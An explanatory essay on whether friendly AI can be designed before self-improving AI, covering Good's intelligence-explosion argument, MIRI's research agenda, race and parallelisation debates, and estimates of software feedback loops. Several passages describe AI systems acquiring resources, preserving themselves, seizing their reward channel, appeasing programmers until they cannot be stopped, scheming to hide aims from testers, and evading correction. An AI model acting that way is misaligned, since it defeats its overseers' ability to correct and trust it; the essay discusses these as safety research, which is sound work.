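# Can a friendly AI be designed before uncontrolled self-improving AI appears, and who should build it?

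## What does the question mean, and where did it come from?

Friendly AI is a very capable artificial intelligence whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it changes itself. Unfriendly AI is a very capable AI without such goals, whether its makers were malicious, careless or mistaken. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at a small American non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, brought the term "friendly AI" into use in 2001. From about 2000, he and a few other writers argued that an AI able to improve itself would be disastrous unless its goals were right from the start, and that working out how to give it such goals might take longer than building a dangerous machine. This raised the questions of whether friendly AI could come first and whom the world could trust to build it.

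### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A single system that could draft a contract, plan a chemistry experiment and learn a firm's bookkeeping would qualify, but even an excellent chess program would not. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggested that it would surpass the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse.

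Self-improving AI is AI that does the research needed to produce more capable AI. Early texts usually described a program that rewrites its own source code; a present-day example would be a model that writes and tests the software for training its successor. An intelligence explosion is a run of self-improvement in which each gain speeds up the next. For example, the first generation of AI might take a year to produce a better one, the second six months, and the third three months. If every generation took a year, the improvement would be steady and would not count as an explosion.

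A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. An emulation of a retired physicist, for example, should remember her students and make the kinds of mistakes she makes. Older texts often call such a program an upload. Brain-like AI, called neuromorphic AI in older texts, uses some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. For example, a program might sort photographs using a learning rule found in the visual cortex.

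"Friendly" describes how an AI acts, whether or not it feels affection for anyone. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the paper that set out the idea, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. A friendly traffic controller there would send cars down whichever side in fact causes fewer accidents. For harder cases, the paper relies on individual choice: the AI should cause no involuntary pain or death, and should try to fulfil people's requests. A short introduction from the same year, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines friendly actions as those that benefit humanity on the whole. Neither definition specifies whose idea of benefit counts, or for how long. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) ask what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had made their own values, including slavery, the permanent goal of their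 machines. They think a friendly AI has to leave room for moral progress.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument for an intelligence explosion is older than the terms now used to discuss it. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, made it in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. Good (1959) expected that a sufficiently capable machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Three years later, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) sketched a route. Researchers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then enlarge it, at many times the expense, until it had that of a baby.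 They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a bigger and more economical machine. Good wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He guessed that it would arrive in 1978.

The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

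1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

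Most quotations stop before the proviso, as James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

The fourth step needs a further argument, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers argues that people designed the first machine, so it cannot be better than the best machine people can design. If it can design something better than that, it can design something better than itself. Even then, the improvements might level off. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 per cent to a machine's intelligence, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. The machines would improve for ever but never get more than about 21 per cent above where they started. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink like this, and the five steps do not guarantee such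 gains.

Chalmers also restates the argument with explicit conditions. Its premises are that human-level AI will exist within centuries, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and that superintelligence will follow within decades of that. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, unwillingness or active prevention. So the argument does not make superintelligence inevitable, because people who saw it coming might decide to stop it. The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured and compared between systems. Chalmers adopts this assumption for simplicity and admits that others may dispute it.

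A separate argument concerns speed. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and human-level AI takes over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, all the later doublings would fit within four years of the start. Physical limits would stop the process long before speed became infinite, but Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

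The dates people attached to these arguments have been poor predictions. In a 1965 paper, Good predicted the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted an intelligence explosion before 2021. In 2010, Chalmers put the odds of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat better than even and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

Good later lost his optimism. He opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In biographical notes from 1998, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction". He now thought that nobody could prevent the machines from taking over, because of international competition.

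### Why the danger would not require malice

Good had not explained in any detail why a machine might turn out badly. The usual illustration appears in *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky describes a scenario that a sceptic might raise. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, and the AI converts the entire solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. It does this because more hardware helps with the problem and people live on the raw material, not out of ill will.

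Muehlhauser and Bostrom make the general argument that almost any final goal is easier to reach for an AI that preserves itself, acquires resources and improves its own abilities, so an AI capable of planning will tend to do all three. People depend on some of the same resources and would resist losing them, which makes them an obstacle to the AI. The outcome then depends on the difference in power, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom compare the human position to that of chimpanzees, who are in no position to negotiate with humans.

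Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (published in 2008), gives a reason to expect the goal to leave people out. Human minds occupy a tiny dot in the space of all possible minds, and any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. He argues that people overlook this because they predict other minds by consulting their own. He cites a 1996 experiment in which Barrett and Keil told subjects about a supercomputer, "Uncomp", whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. The subjects still tended to interpret and retell stories about it as though it had humanlike limits. This is evidence about human intuition, not direct evidence about what an AI would do.

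In the chapter, Yudkowsky argues that what an AI can do doesn't determine what it will want to do. He calls it the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" to argue that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity because it could. A superintelligence could also bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but nobody expects it to. Arguing that an AI will cure diseases because it could is the same mistake. His own claim is about engineering. Builders have to choose a design whose good effects they can vouch for, and most designs are not like that.

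A common reply is that an AI able to rewrite its own code would discard any goal its makers gave it. Yudkowsky answers that being able to change one's motives is no reason to do so; a person who does not want people to die would refuse a pill that made murder enjoyable. By the same argument, an AI with a bad goal would have just as little reason to give it up. Another common reply is that greater intelligence brings better morals. Muehlhauser and Bostrom deny the link, because a search for effective plans can serve any goal, and they observe that clever and immoral people are easy to find. This shows that intelligence can exist without good motives, but the argument from possible minds does not establish how often that would happen in machines people had actually built.

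Good intentions do not prevent failure either. Yudkowsky distinguishes technical failure, where the AI does not work as its makers believe, from philosophical failure, where it does but they have built the wrong thing, as the Greeks would have done. A technical failure might happen if researchers combine working algorithms without deeply understanding the whole system, yet become vaguely confident that it will be friendly. Their lack of understanding would not be fatal in itself if they were aware of it.

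### How a theory became a choice of strategies

In an April email titled *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced the first draft of what became *Creating Friendly AI*. He had meant to spend a little time on it as a small paper within a larger work on designing AI, but eight months later it was more than twice as long as the rest of that work. The Singularity Institute planned to build a friendly AI itself.

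Ten years on, the theory was still far from a design. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute listed open problems, grouped under architectures, goals and strategy. Under architectures he asked, for instance, how an AI could keep its goals when its picture of the world changed. If a goal refers to things that do not exist in the AI's improved physics, it is no longer clear what the AI should do. Under goals he asked how to extract consistent aims from human beings, whose preferences contradict one another. He conceded that most of the problems had not been stated precisely and that doing so was part of the work. A reader objected that he sounded remarkably certain that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers must save the world, given how little anybody knew about the problems.

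One of the strategy questions was whether people should hasten whole brain emulation so that emulated humans could solve the problems of friendly AI. Emulated researchers might think faster than biological ones and examine their own preferences more directly, but the neuroscience that emulation requires might first let somebody build a dangerous brain-like AI. Muehlhauser left the question open and returned to it in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a list of 25 questions. The list also covers how anyone could be sure that a team building friendly AI would be altruistic, and how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that the work could go slowly.

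In 2013 Muehlhauser described what he thought was at stake. He took the present state of the world to be unstable, and expected it to settle within a couple of centuries into one of four lasting conditions:

- friendly AI;
- unfriendly AI;
- human extinction from some other cause;
- a global government powerful enough to prevent AGI, and perhaps brain emulation and some other technologies as well.

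He allowed for exceptions, such as a nuclear war that left about 100,000 survivors and delayed the decision for centuries. The scheme explains why these writers treated the subject as a race. If only the first outcome is good, and unfriendly AI is easier to build, then doing nothing means accepting one of the other three. The scheme's weak point is that it uses "friendly" to mean both under control and good for people in general. An AI that faithfully served one government or company at everyone else's expense would meet only the first condition. The scheme also has no obvious place for a world of many AIs with differing goals, none of them dominant.

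### What has changed since

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. It has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

*Creating Friendly AI* assumed that programmers would design an AI's system of goals and understand how its parts fitted together. Today's developers instead train a very large network of simple artificial neurons. They adjust the strengths of its connections until it predicts human writing well, then reinforce the answers and actions they approve of. Nobody writes the resulting goals into the program. Good came closer to describing this than Yudkowsky did. He expected "vast artificial neural circuitry", and in 1962 he compared training such a machine to training a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative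 reinforcement.

Training looks much like the route Yudkowsky warned about, in which people accumulate methods that work before they understand them. But a model that has learned from human writing and human approval is hardly a random pick from the space of possible minds, so the petunia comparison is weaker than it was. We cannot tell from the old arguments whether goals acquired this way would stay good through a long run of self-improvement.

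Researchers now speak of alignment rather than friendliness, meaning the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. The new term covers more ordinary work, such as getting a coding assistant to admit that a test failed. It also blurs a distinction that "friendly" made clearer, between what an AI's makers intend and what is good for humanity, which may differ.

That matters more now that the makers are large companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In his 2011 list, Muehlhauser treated corporations mainly as outsiders that might fund safety work or threaten the people doing it.

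## Why might a friendly AI take longer to design than a dangerous one?

The race these writers described is alarming only if friendly AI is likely to lose it, and they had three reasons to think it would. A friendly AI must meet requirements that a dangerous one can ignore. The research needed to meet them may be hard to divide among many people. Much of what researchers learn would also help someone who ignored the requirements.

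### The extra requirements

An unfriendly AI needs only to be capable, while a friendly one also needs good goals that last. Anyone able to build a friendly AI could build a dangerous one by leaving parts out, so friendly AI is at least as hard to build. In 2011 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often on the subject, said that people seemed just barely intelligent enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and that it would be surprising if a friendly one required no more intelligence.

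A friendly AI could be harder to design and still come first. One reader told Dai that inventors use knowledge as well as intelligence, and that knowledge accumulates, which is how the same species came to build both windmills and space shuttles. Friendly AI could also come first if it needed twice as much work but attracted three times as many researchers. The history of engineering gives some reason to doubt that it will attract that much more effort. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026), an essay that compares AI safety with the safety of steam engines, points out that for quite a while effective steam engines frequently exploded and killed people. Engineers could learn from those explosions, but people might not get a second attempt after a superintelligence escaped control.

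Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that designing an aligned system requires theoretical groundwork that designing a misaligned one does not. Their paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute. They think testing alone cannot establish safety, because a system that searches for solutions may find ones its makers never imagined. They cite an experiment in which Bird and Layzell set an evolutionary algorithm to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

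Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a formal understanding of the problem before anyone built the machine. They compare the task to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to treat the game as a tree of moves and replies and work backwards from the ends. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were supposed to approximate. Nobody had an equivalent description of a beneficial superintelligence.

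One unsolved problem was how to specify human values. Nobody can write out "beneficial" as a formula, so the agenda called for systems that learn what to value. But an agent that learns by maximising the reward it observes may do best by seizing control of the channel that delivers it. Punishing such attempts would only teach the agent to appease its programmers until they could no longer stop it.

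The agenda also includes Muehlhauser's question of how an AI's goals can survive a change in its model of the world, under the name "ontology identification". Suppose the makers want an AI to produce diamond, and define diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. If the AI then replaces its atomic physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer basic objects, it needs a way to identify which patterns in the new model count as diamond. For a goal such as "flourishing humans", the makers don't even have a definition to start from.

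A self-improving AI must also judge successors more intelligent than itself. It cannot work out what a successor would do in every situation, because that would require being as intelligent as the successor. It has to reason more abstractly that its own reasoning is sound, and that a successor that reasons the same way is therefore sound too. In formal logic, this runs into Löb's theorem, which shows that if a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that trusted its own proofs in this way for every P could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So an AI that required a proof of soundness before each upgrade could not consistently produce one for a successor that used the same logic. Soares and Fallenstein accept that practical systems will rely more on probabilities than on proofs, but report that many of the obstacles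 carry over to early versions of probabilistic logic.

Finally, programmers will make mistakes, so the AI has to let them correct it, a property called corrigibility. The shutdown problem is a toy version of this, in which the task is to design preferences that make an AI switch itself off when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. Simply penalising deception does not work, because an AI that still has a reason to resist correction will look for behaviour that falls outside the definition of deception.

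Developers have since built very capable systems without general solutions to any of these problems, as Soares and Fallenstein had warned might happen. This supports the half of the argument about capability, which evidently did not need the theory. Whether friendliness needs it is still in dispute.

### How strict are the requirements?

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, thought the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had set too strict a standard for friendly AI. In a 2010 essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who built advanced AGI would very probably bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He could not find a clear argument for it, so he put one together. In his version, an AGI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very fast, and would then probably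 turn out to be one of the many kinds of mind that do not fit with fragile human values. He thought the argument was valid but did not accept its premises. He also asked what "provably" could mean, since a proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about the world. He agreed that AGI carried significant risks. But if friendliness requires care and good judgement rather than proof, much of MIRI's agenda is optional and friendly AI would take less extra time to design.

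Language models give a stronger reason to think that the early writers overestimated the gap, because programmers no longer have to specify human values by hand, at least in ordinary cases. To predict what people write, a model has to learn a lot about what they want and condemn. If asked whether to burn down a house to get rid of the mice, it will say no, as most people would, even though no programmer wrote a rule for that case.

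A model can know what people value without acting on it, though. Its training text includes both good and bad characters, and it can imitate either. On one account of current methods, human feedback mainly selects one of the many characters a model can already play and makes it stable, while teaching the model few new values. If so, the extra requirement still exists, but meeting it may take little work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports this for present systems. In its experiments, adding synthetic text to the data used in the first stage of training gave the model better tendencies before any feedback began. The method needed no new algorithm, worked alongside later training, and had a marginal effect on general capabilities.

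The remaining disagreement is about what happens when such a mind starts to change itself. In the discussion of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, says he thinks an AI with a good disposition would be enough. He argues that each generation of humans hands the world to the next without first proving that its children's values will stay fixed, and nobody calls that a failure. Benson-Tilsen replies that people know roughly what their children will value because the children are human. He thinks someone designing a new kind of mind has to understand what values are, including how they hold up when the mind reflects on itself. How much of the early agenda a language model needs depends on how much human reliability it has picked up along with language, which nobody yet knows how to measure.

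### Work that people cannot share out

The second reason comes from Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), where FAI means friendly AI. He expected friendly AI to depend on mathematical insights that build on one another. He thought the builders of a dangerous AI could more easily combine many separate pieces and get further through sheer computing power. Extra people and money would then speed up the dangerous project more.

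Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that friendly AI needs 30 years of work in which each step depends on the one before, while dangerous AI needs 6,000 researcher-years, which can be divided among any number of people. With 200 researchers, the dangerous project would also take 30 years. With 2,000, it would take three years, and the friendly project would still need another 27. Making the friendly team ten times larger too would not speed it up.

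Yudkowsky reached the uncomfortable conclusion that slower economic growth might be good news. He would have preferred the deadline for designing a friendly AI to fall in 2055 rather than 2035. He did not propose trying to slow the economy, which he thought would achieve very little and might be risky.

Real research mixes work that can be shared among many people with work that has to be done in sequence, and Soares later gave a hypothetical example. In it, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of those in parallel, in pieces of five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years apiece, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal because the 25-year pieces can't be finished in time, even if it also completes all 900 years of shareable work. Soares counts watching how existing models behave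 as largely shareable. He thinks finding the right concepts is mostly sequential, because a field sometimes has to wait for a generation of researchers who grew up with its half-right ideas and can see past them.

Katja Grace, in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, accepts Yudkowsky's assumptions but disputes his claim about growth. If the economy grows but the population does not, each person gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several people, each starting from ignorance, and this should help work that is hard to divide among people. In the example, tools that doubled everyone's output would cut both the friendly project and the dangerous one, with 200 researchers, to 15 years, so they would still tie. Growth hurts the friendly project when it brings more people or hardware into AI, and the field has gained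 enormous amounts of both since 2013. Grace's objection is sound, but AI's actual growth looks more like the kind Yudkowsky feared.

The premise that safety work is less easily divided among researchers is harder to defend. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, objected in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that the argument relied on a long list of claims. He guessed that each had at most even odds of being true, and that the chance of all of them being true was less than 1 per cent. He also thought it ridiculous to say that adding people to a dam project would make the builders less likely to understand the dam before it went up. Yudkowsky answered that any event, even one that has happened, can be made to look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. His own guess was odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that friendly AI has more of these insight-heavy,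 sequential problems.

Other readers pointed out that institutions such as peer review let mathematicians explore new areas quickly by building on each other's results. One suspected that sequential work also limited progress in computer chips. Because chip research had plenty of money and friendly AI had hardly any, a little extra funding might achieve much more in friendly AI.

### Solving the problem in stages

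Yudkowsky's argument assumes that people must do the sequential work, and must do it before capable AI exists. Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, rejected both assumptions. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs of not much more than human ability, running 1,200 times as fast, should solve it in less than a month. Speed shortens sequential work as well as work that can be shared. At that rate, the 30 years of sequential work in the example would take about nine days.

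Shulman thought that people could keep such AIs in check much as they restrain one another from crime, but with better tools, since designers can test copies of an AI, read its internal states and alter its inhibitions. They could then use the AIs to improve the checks before allowing anything more capable. He imagined giving the AIs small tasks, such as finding a machine-checkable proof of a lemma or predicting which of ten papers a researcher would find useful. People would spot-check the results.

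Dai objected that fitting 50 years of work into a month leaves people very little time to check it. He also thought that the hard part of friendliness was philosophy, and that an AI of this kind would probably be better at technical problems. It would then speed up work on more powerful AI more than work on making AI friendly. Shulman replied that strong technical skills could still produce better monitoring software, or AIs with more aptitude for philosophy. Soares and Fallenstein would not ask an AI that has reasons to deceive its programmers to work out how to remove those reasons, because nobody can safely give it that task.

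Christiano's version relies less on speed. He recommends solving real problems one at a time, beginning with training models on people's judgements of the models' actions. He expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. In his view, almost all the arguments that such training must fail apply only to AI beyond human level, and nobody has shown how far beyond. If they apply only to AI well beyond human level, researchers will have AI to help them before they need the full theory.

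Part of this plan is now in operation. Anthropic has set AI agents to work on alignment research, and it scores each method by how much it closes the gap between a model's starting performance and the best possible. A method that raises a model from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half the gap. A test hidden from the agent checks whether the improvement carries over to new situations, and other tests check that the model has not lost general ability. With a score like this, agents can try different ideas in parallel, so some alignment research can be divided among many agents. The problems in MIRI's agenda are harder to divide because much of the work is deciding what a good answer would be.

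The plan also needs time at each stage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if development runs twice as fast, AI of any given ability is the most advanced available for half as long. A model that is useful for safety research and still easy to control might be the most advanced for one year instead of two. Researchers could keep using it afterwards, but its more dangerous successor would already exist.

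### Knowledge that helps both projects

The third reason is that progress towards friendly AI may bring dangerous AI closer. In 2011 Dai suggested that researchers might confine themselves to topics useful only for friendliness, such as metaethics and metaphilosophy (the study of how philosophical problems get solved). He regarded logical uncertainty, and to a lesser extent decision theory, as dual-use. Logical uncertainty is doubt about the consequences of things one already knows. For example, somebody may know every part of a complicated machine and still not know where it will send a ball. Any capable AI has to handle such doubt, whatever its goals. Dai thought researchers working on dual-use topics would be unlikely to keep their results secret for long.

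Benson-Tilsen thinks that alignment researchers who avoided studying how AI works, or who did not publish, could not learn enough to solve alignment. Those who studied how AI works in public have not solved it either, and he claims that their research "has meaningfully accelerated AI capabilities". He expects partial brain emulations to accelerate capabilities too.

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI as alignment research. OpenAI then applied it to a language model called InstructGPT. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* reports that a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, performed as well as one with 175 billion, so making a model do what people asked had made it as useful as a much larger one.

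Estimates of how much this hastened dangerous AI are guesses. Christiano's "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He says somebody else would soon have developed the method. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place, credits RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and compares ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replies that the public had underestimated language models and was bound to realize this soon. Early work on scaling up language models is another case. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, has confirmed that it took place in the safety team he had started at OpenAI, partly so that people would take the team's forecasts seriously.

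These examples show that safety research can speed up AI, but not that it always does. Byrnes draws the line differently from Dai. For AI that learns by trial and error, he separates the question of what the system should aim at from the question of how to make it good at reaching its aims. Builders must answer the second question to get a powerful AI at all, so somebody will. They can get a powerful AI without a good answer to the first, so Byrnes thinks work on it does little to speed up AI and may never happen unless safety researchers do it. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this work is probably safe but doubts it will succeed, partly for the same reason. It avoids the core of how intelligence works, so it probably cannot explain how an intelligent mind keeps its values.

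Alignment methods can also be dual-use in a more direct way. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a method that gives people fine control over an AI gives it to malicious people too. An AI that perfectly obeyed a terrorist would not be "friendly" in the early writers' sense. The paper recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of this risk, and that researchers look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone more control over AI.

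### How much work is left?

People who follow alignment research closely disagree about how much work remains. *How hard a problem is alignment?* concludes that the work will "very likely not" be finished in time. In the discussion of the essay, its author estimated that the field might be 10 per cent done, overwhelmingly because of progress in the last five years or so. At that pace, the rest would take another 45 years. A reader objected that better tools, cheap experiments and faster communication were making researchers much more productive. The author agreed, but pointed out that the last five years had already benefited from many of these improvements.

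Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful and has written that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, an essay from the American think tank AEI, quotes him to support its argument that the leading companies are making progress as their models grow. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds reason to hope that the trend will last, with one important exception. Current models already show considerable awareness of their own situation. If they began to scheme, hiding their real aims from testers, researchers would struggle even to measure alignment, and good results would no longer show that the work was nearly finished.

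## How close is AI to improving itself?

The time left for alignment research depends partly on how soon AI takes over AI research and how fast progress goes after that. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect AI to do most, and possibly all, of AI research within a few years. Whether an intelligence explosion would follow depends on the strength of the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research.

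### The feedback loop

The loop has four steps:

1. AI systems do research on AI. They write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train models.
2. The research improves AI software, which here means everything except the chips: algorithms, training data and the tools around a model.
3. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
4. Those researchers improve the software again.

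Better chips could create a similar feedback loop, but more slowly, because chip factories take years to build, while a company can start using a better model almost at once. The AI workforce could also be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of expert research. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models.

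Diminishing returns slow progress, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Chalmers assumed in his argument about speed that every doubling would take the same amount of research. In the standard model, doublings can get harder, and a single number, r, describes how much harder. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software "doubles" when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when the AI improves in some other way that helps research as much.

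Suppose r is 2 and the field has done 100 units of research so far. Another 100 units would double software twice. The first doubling comes at 141 units and takes 41. The second runs from 141 to 200 and takes 59, which is 1.41 times as much work. But if AI does all the research, the first doubling has also doubled the workforce, so the second takes only 0.71 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the model gives these times in months:

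| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Third | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 6.0 | 12.0 |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. That is physically impossible, so r would have to fall eventually. Nobody knows how far software could improve before then.

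The change could still be dangerous if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which automation has already cut the doubling time for software to one month and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

The formula also assumes that ten researchers working side by side achieve ten times as much as one. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) correct for this, and for the need to run experiments, by multiplying the exponent by a number p. Under their median assumptions, p is 0.3. At r = 2 the second doubling then takes 5.4 months instead of 4.2, and at r = 0.8 it takes 6.3 months instead of 7.1. The threshold is still r = 1, but progress speeds up more gradually above it and slows down more gradually below it.

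### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Eth and Davidson use figures from Epoch AI, which studies AI trends. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for one measure of reinforcement learning. Eth and Davidson's own best guess for AI software is higher, between 1 and 4, because most of these figures leave out gains in what AI can do.

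Davidson and Houlden estimate a median of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start from the 1.4 for image recognition and raise it to about 4 to allow for greater ability and for improvements made after a model's main training. They then lower it to 1.2 because computing power would no longer be growing and discoveries would be getting harder. These adjustments are many times larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the conclusion that progress would accelerate depends heavily on judgement. They give a 60 per cent chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years' progress into less than one.

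Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Two of the three uncertainty ranges extend below 1. If the central estimates held and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. However, the data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains the analysis credits to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which would make the estimates of r too high.

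### Would computing power hold the loop back?

AI systems that do research need computing power both to think and to test their ideas. If the number of these systems multiplies while the number of chips stays fixed, they may end up waiting for chips to run their experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how far these companies shifted from people to chips as chips became relatively cheaper. This measure is called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, extra thinking soon stops helping.

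Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 from one model and roughly zero from the other. The first model counts all the computing power available for research, while the second counts only how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Better algorithms do not raise that number, because they make the experiments and the largest models more powerful by the same proportion. So the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. The data cannot settle that, because there were only 27 observations and the researchers had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing.

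Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could work around the shortage by checking experiments for mistakes before running them, stopping them as soon as the result was clear, and extrapolating from small models to large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. But some discoveries bring large gains only in big training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings fairly small gains in small runs. Big runs also currently take three months or more, though companies can improve a finished model without repeating the whole run.

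### One project or the whole world?

The model treats AI research as a single enterprise, so it cannot show whether one project would leave the others behind. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about this with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement.

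Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools and plans to keep the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected competitors to be more evenly matched when information leaks and they share standards, and less so when success depends on a few crucial design choices.

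Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added "recursivity", the speed at which a project's output feeds back into its own work. He thought this explained why Engelbart failed while human brains enabled people to take over the world. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) adds that farming, science and computers never let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains directly to improve its own thinking.

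He also warned against trusting a smooth trend. When Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor in 1942, he pulled out a control rod in stages. Each time, the neutron level rose and then settled. After one more pull, the level doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. Someone who had only watched the earlier readings would have expected it to settle again. Fermi had calculated where the threshold was, but nobody can yet do the same calculation for AI.

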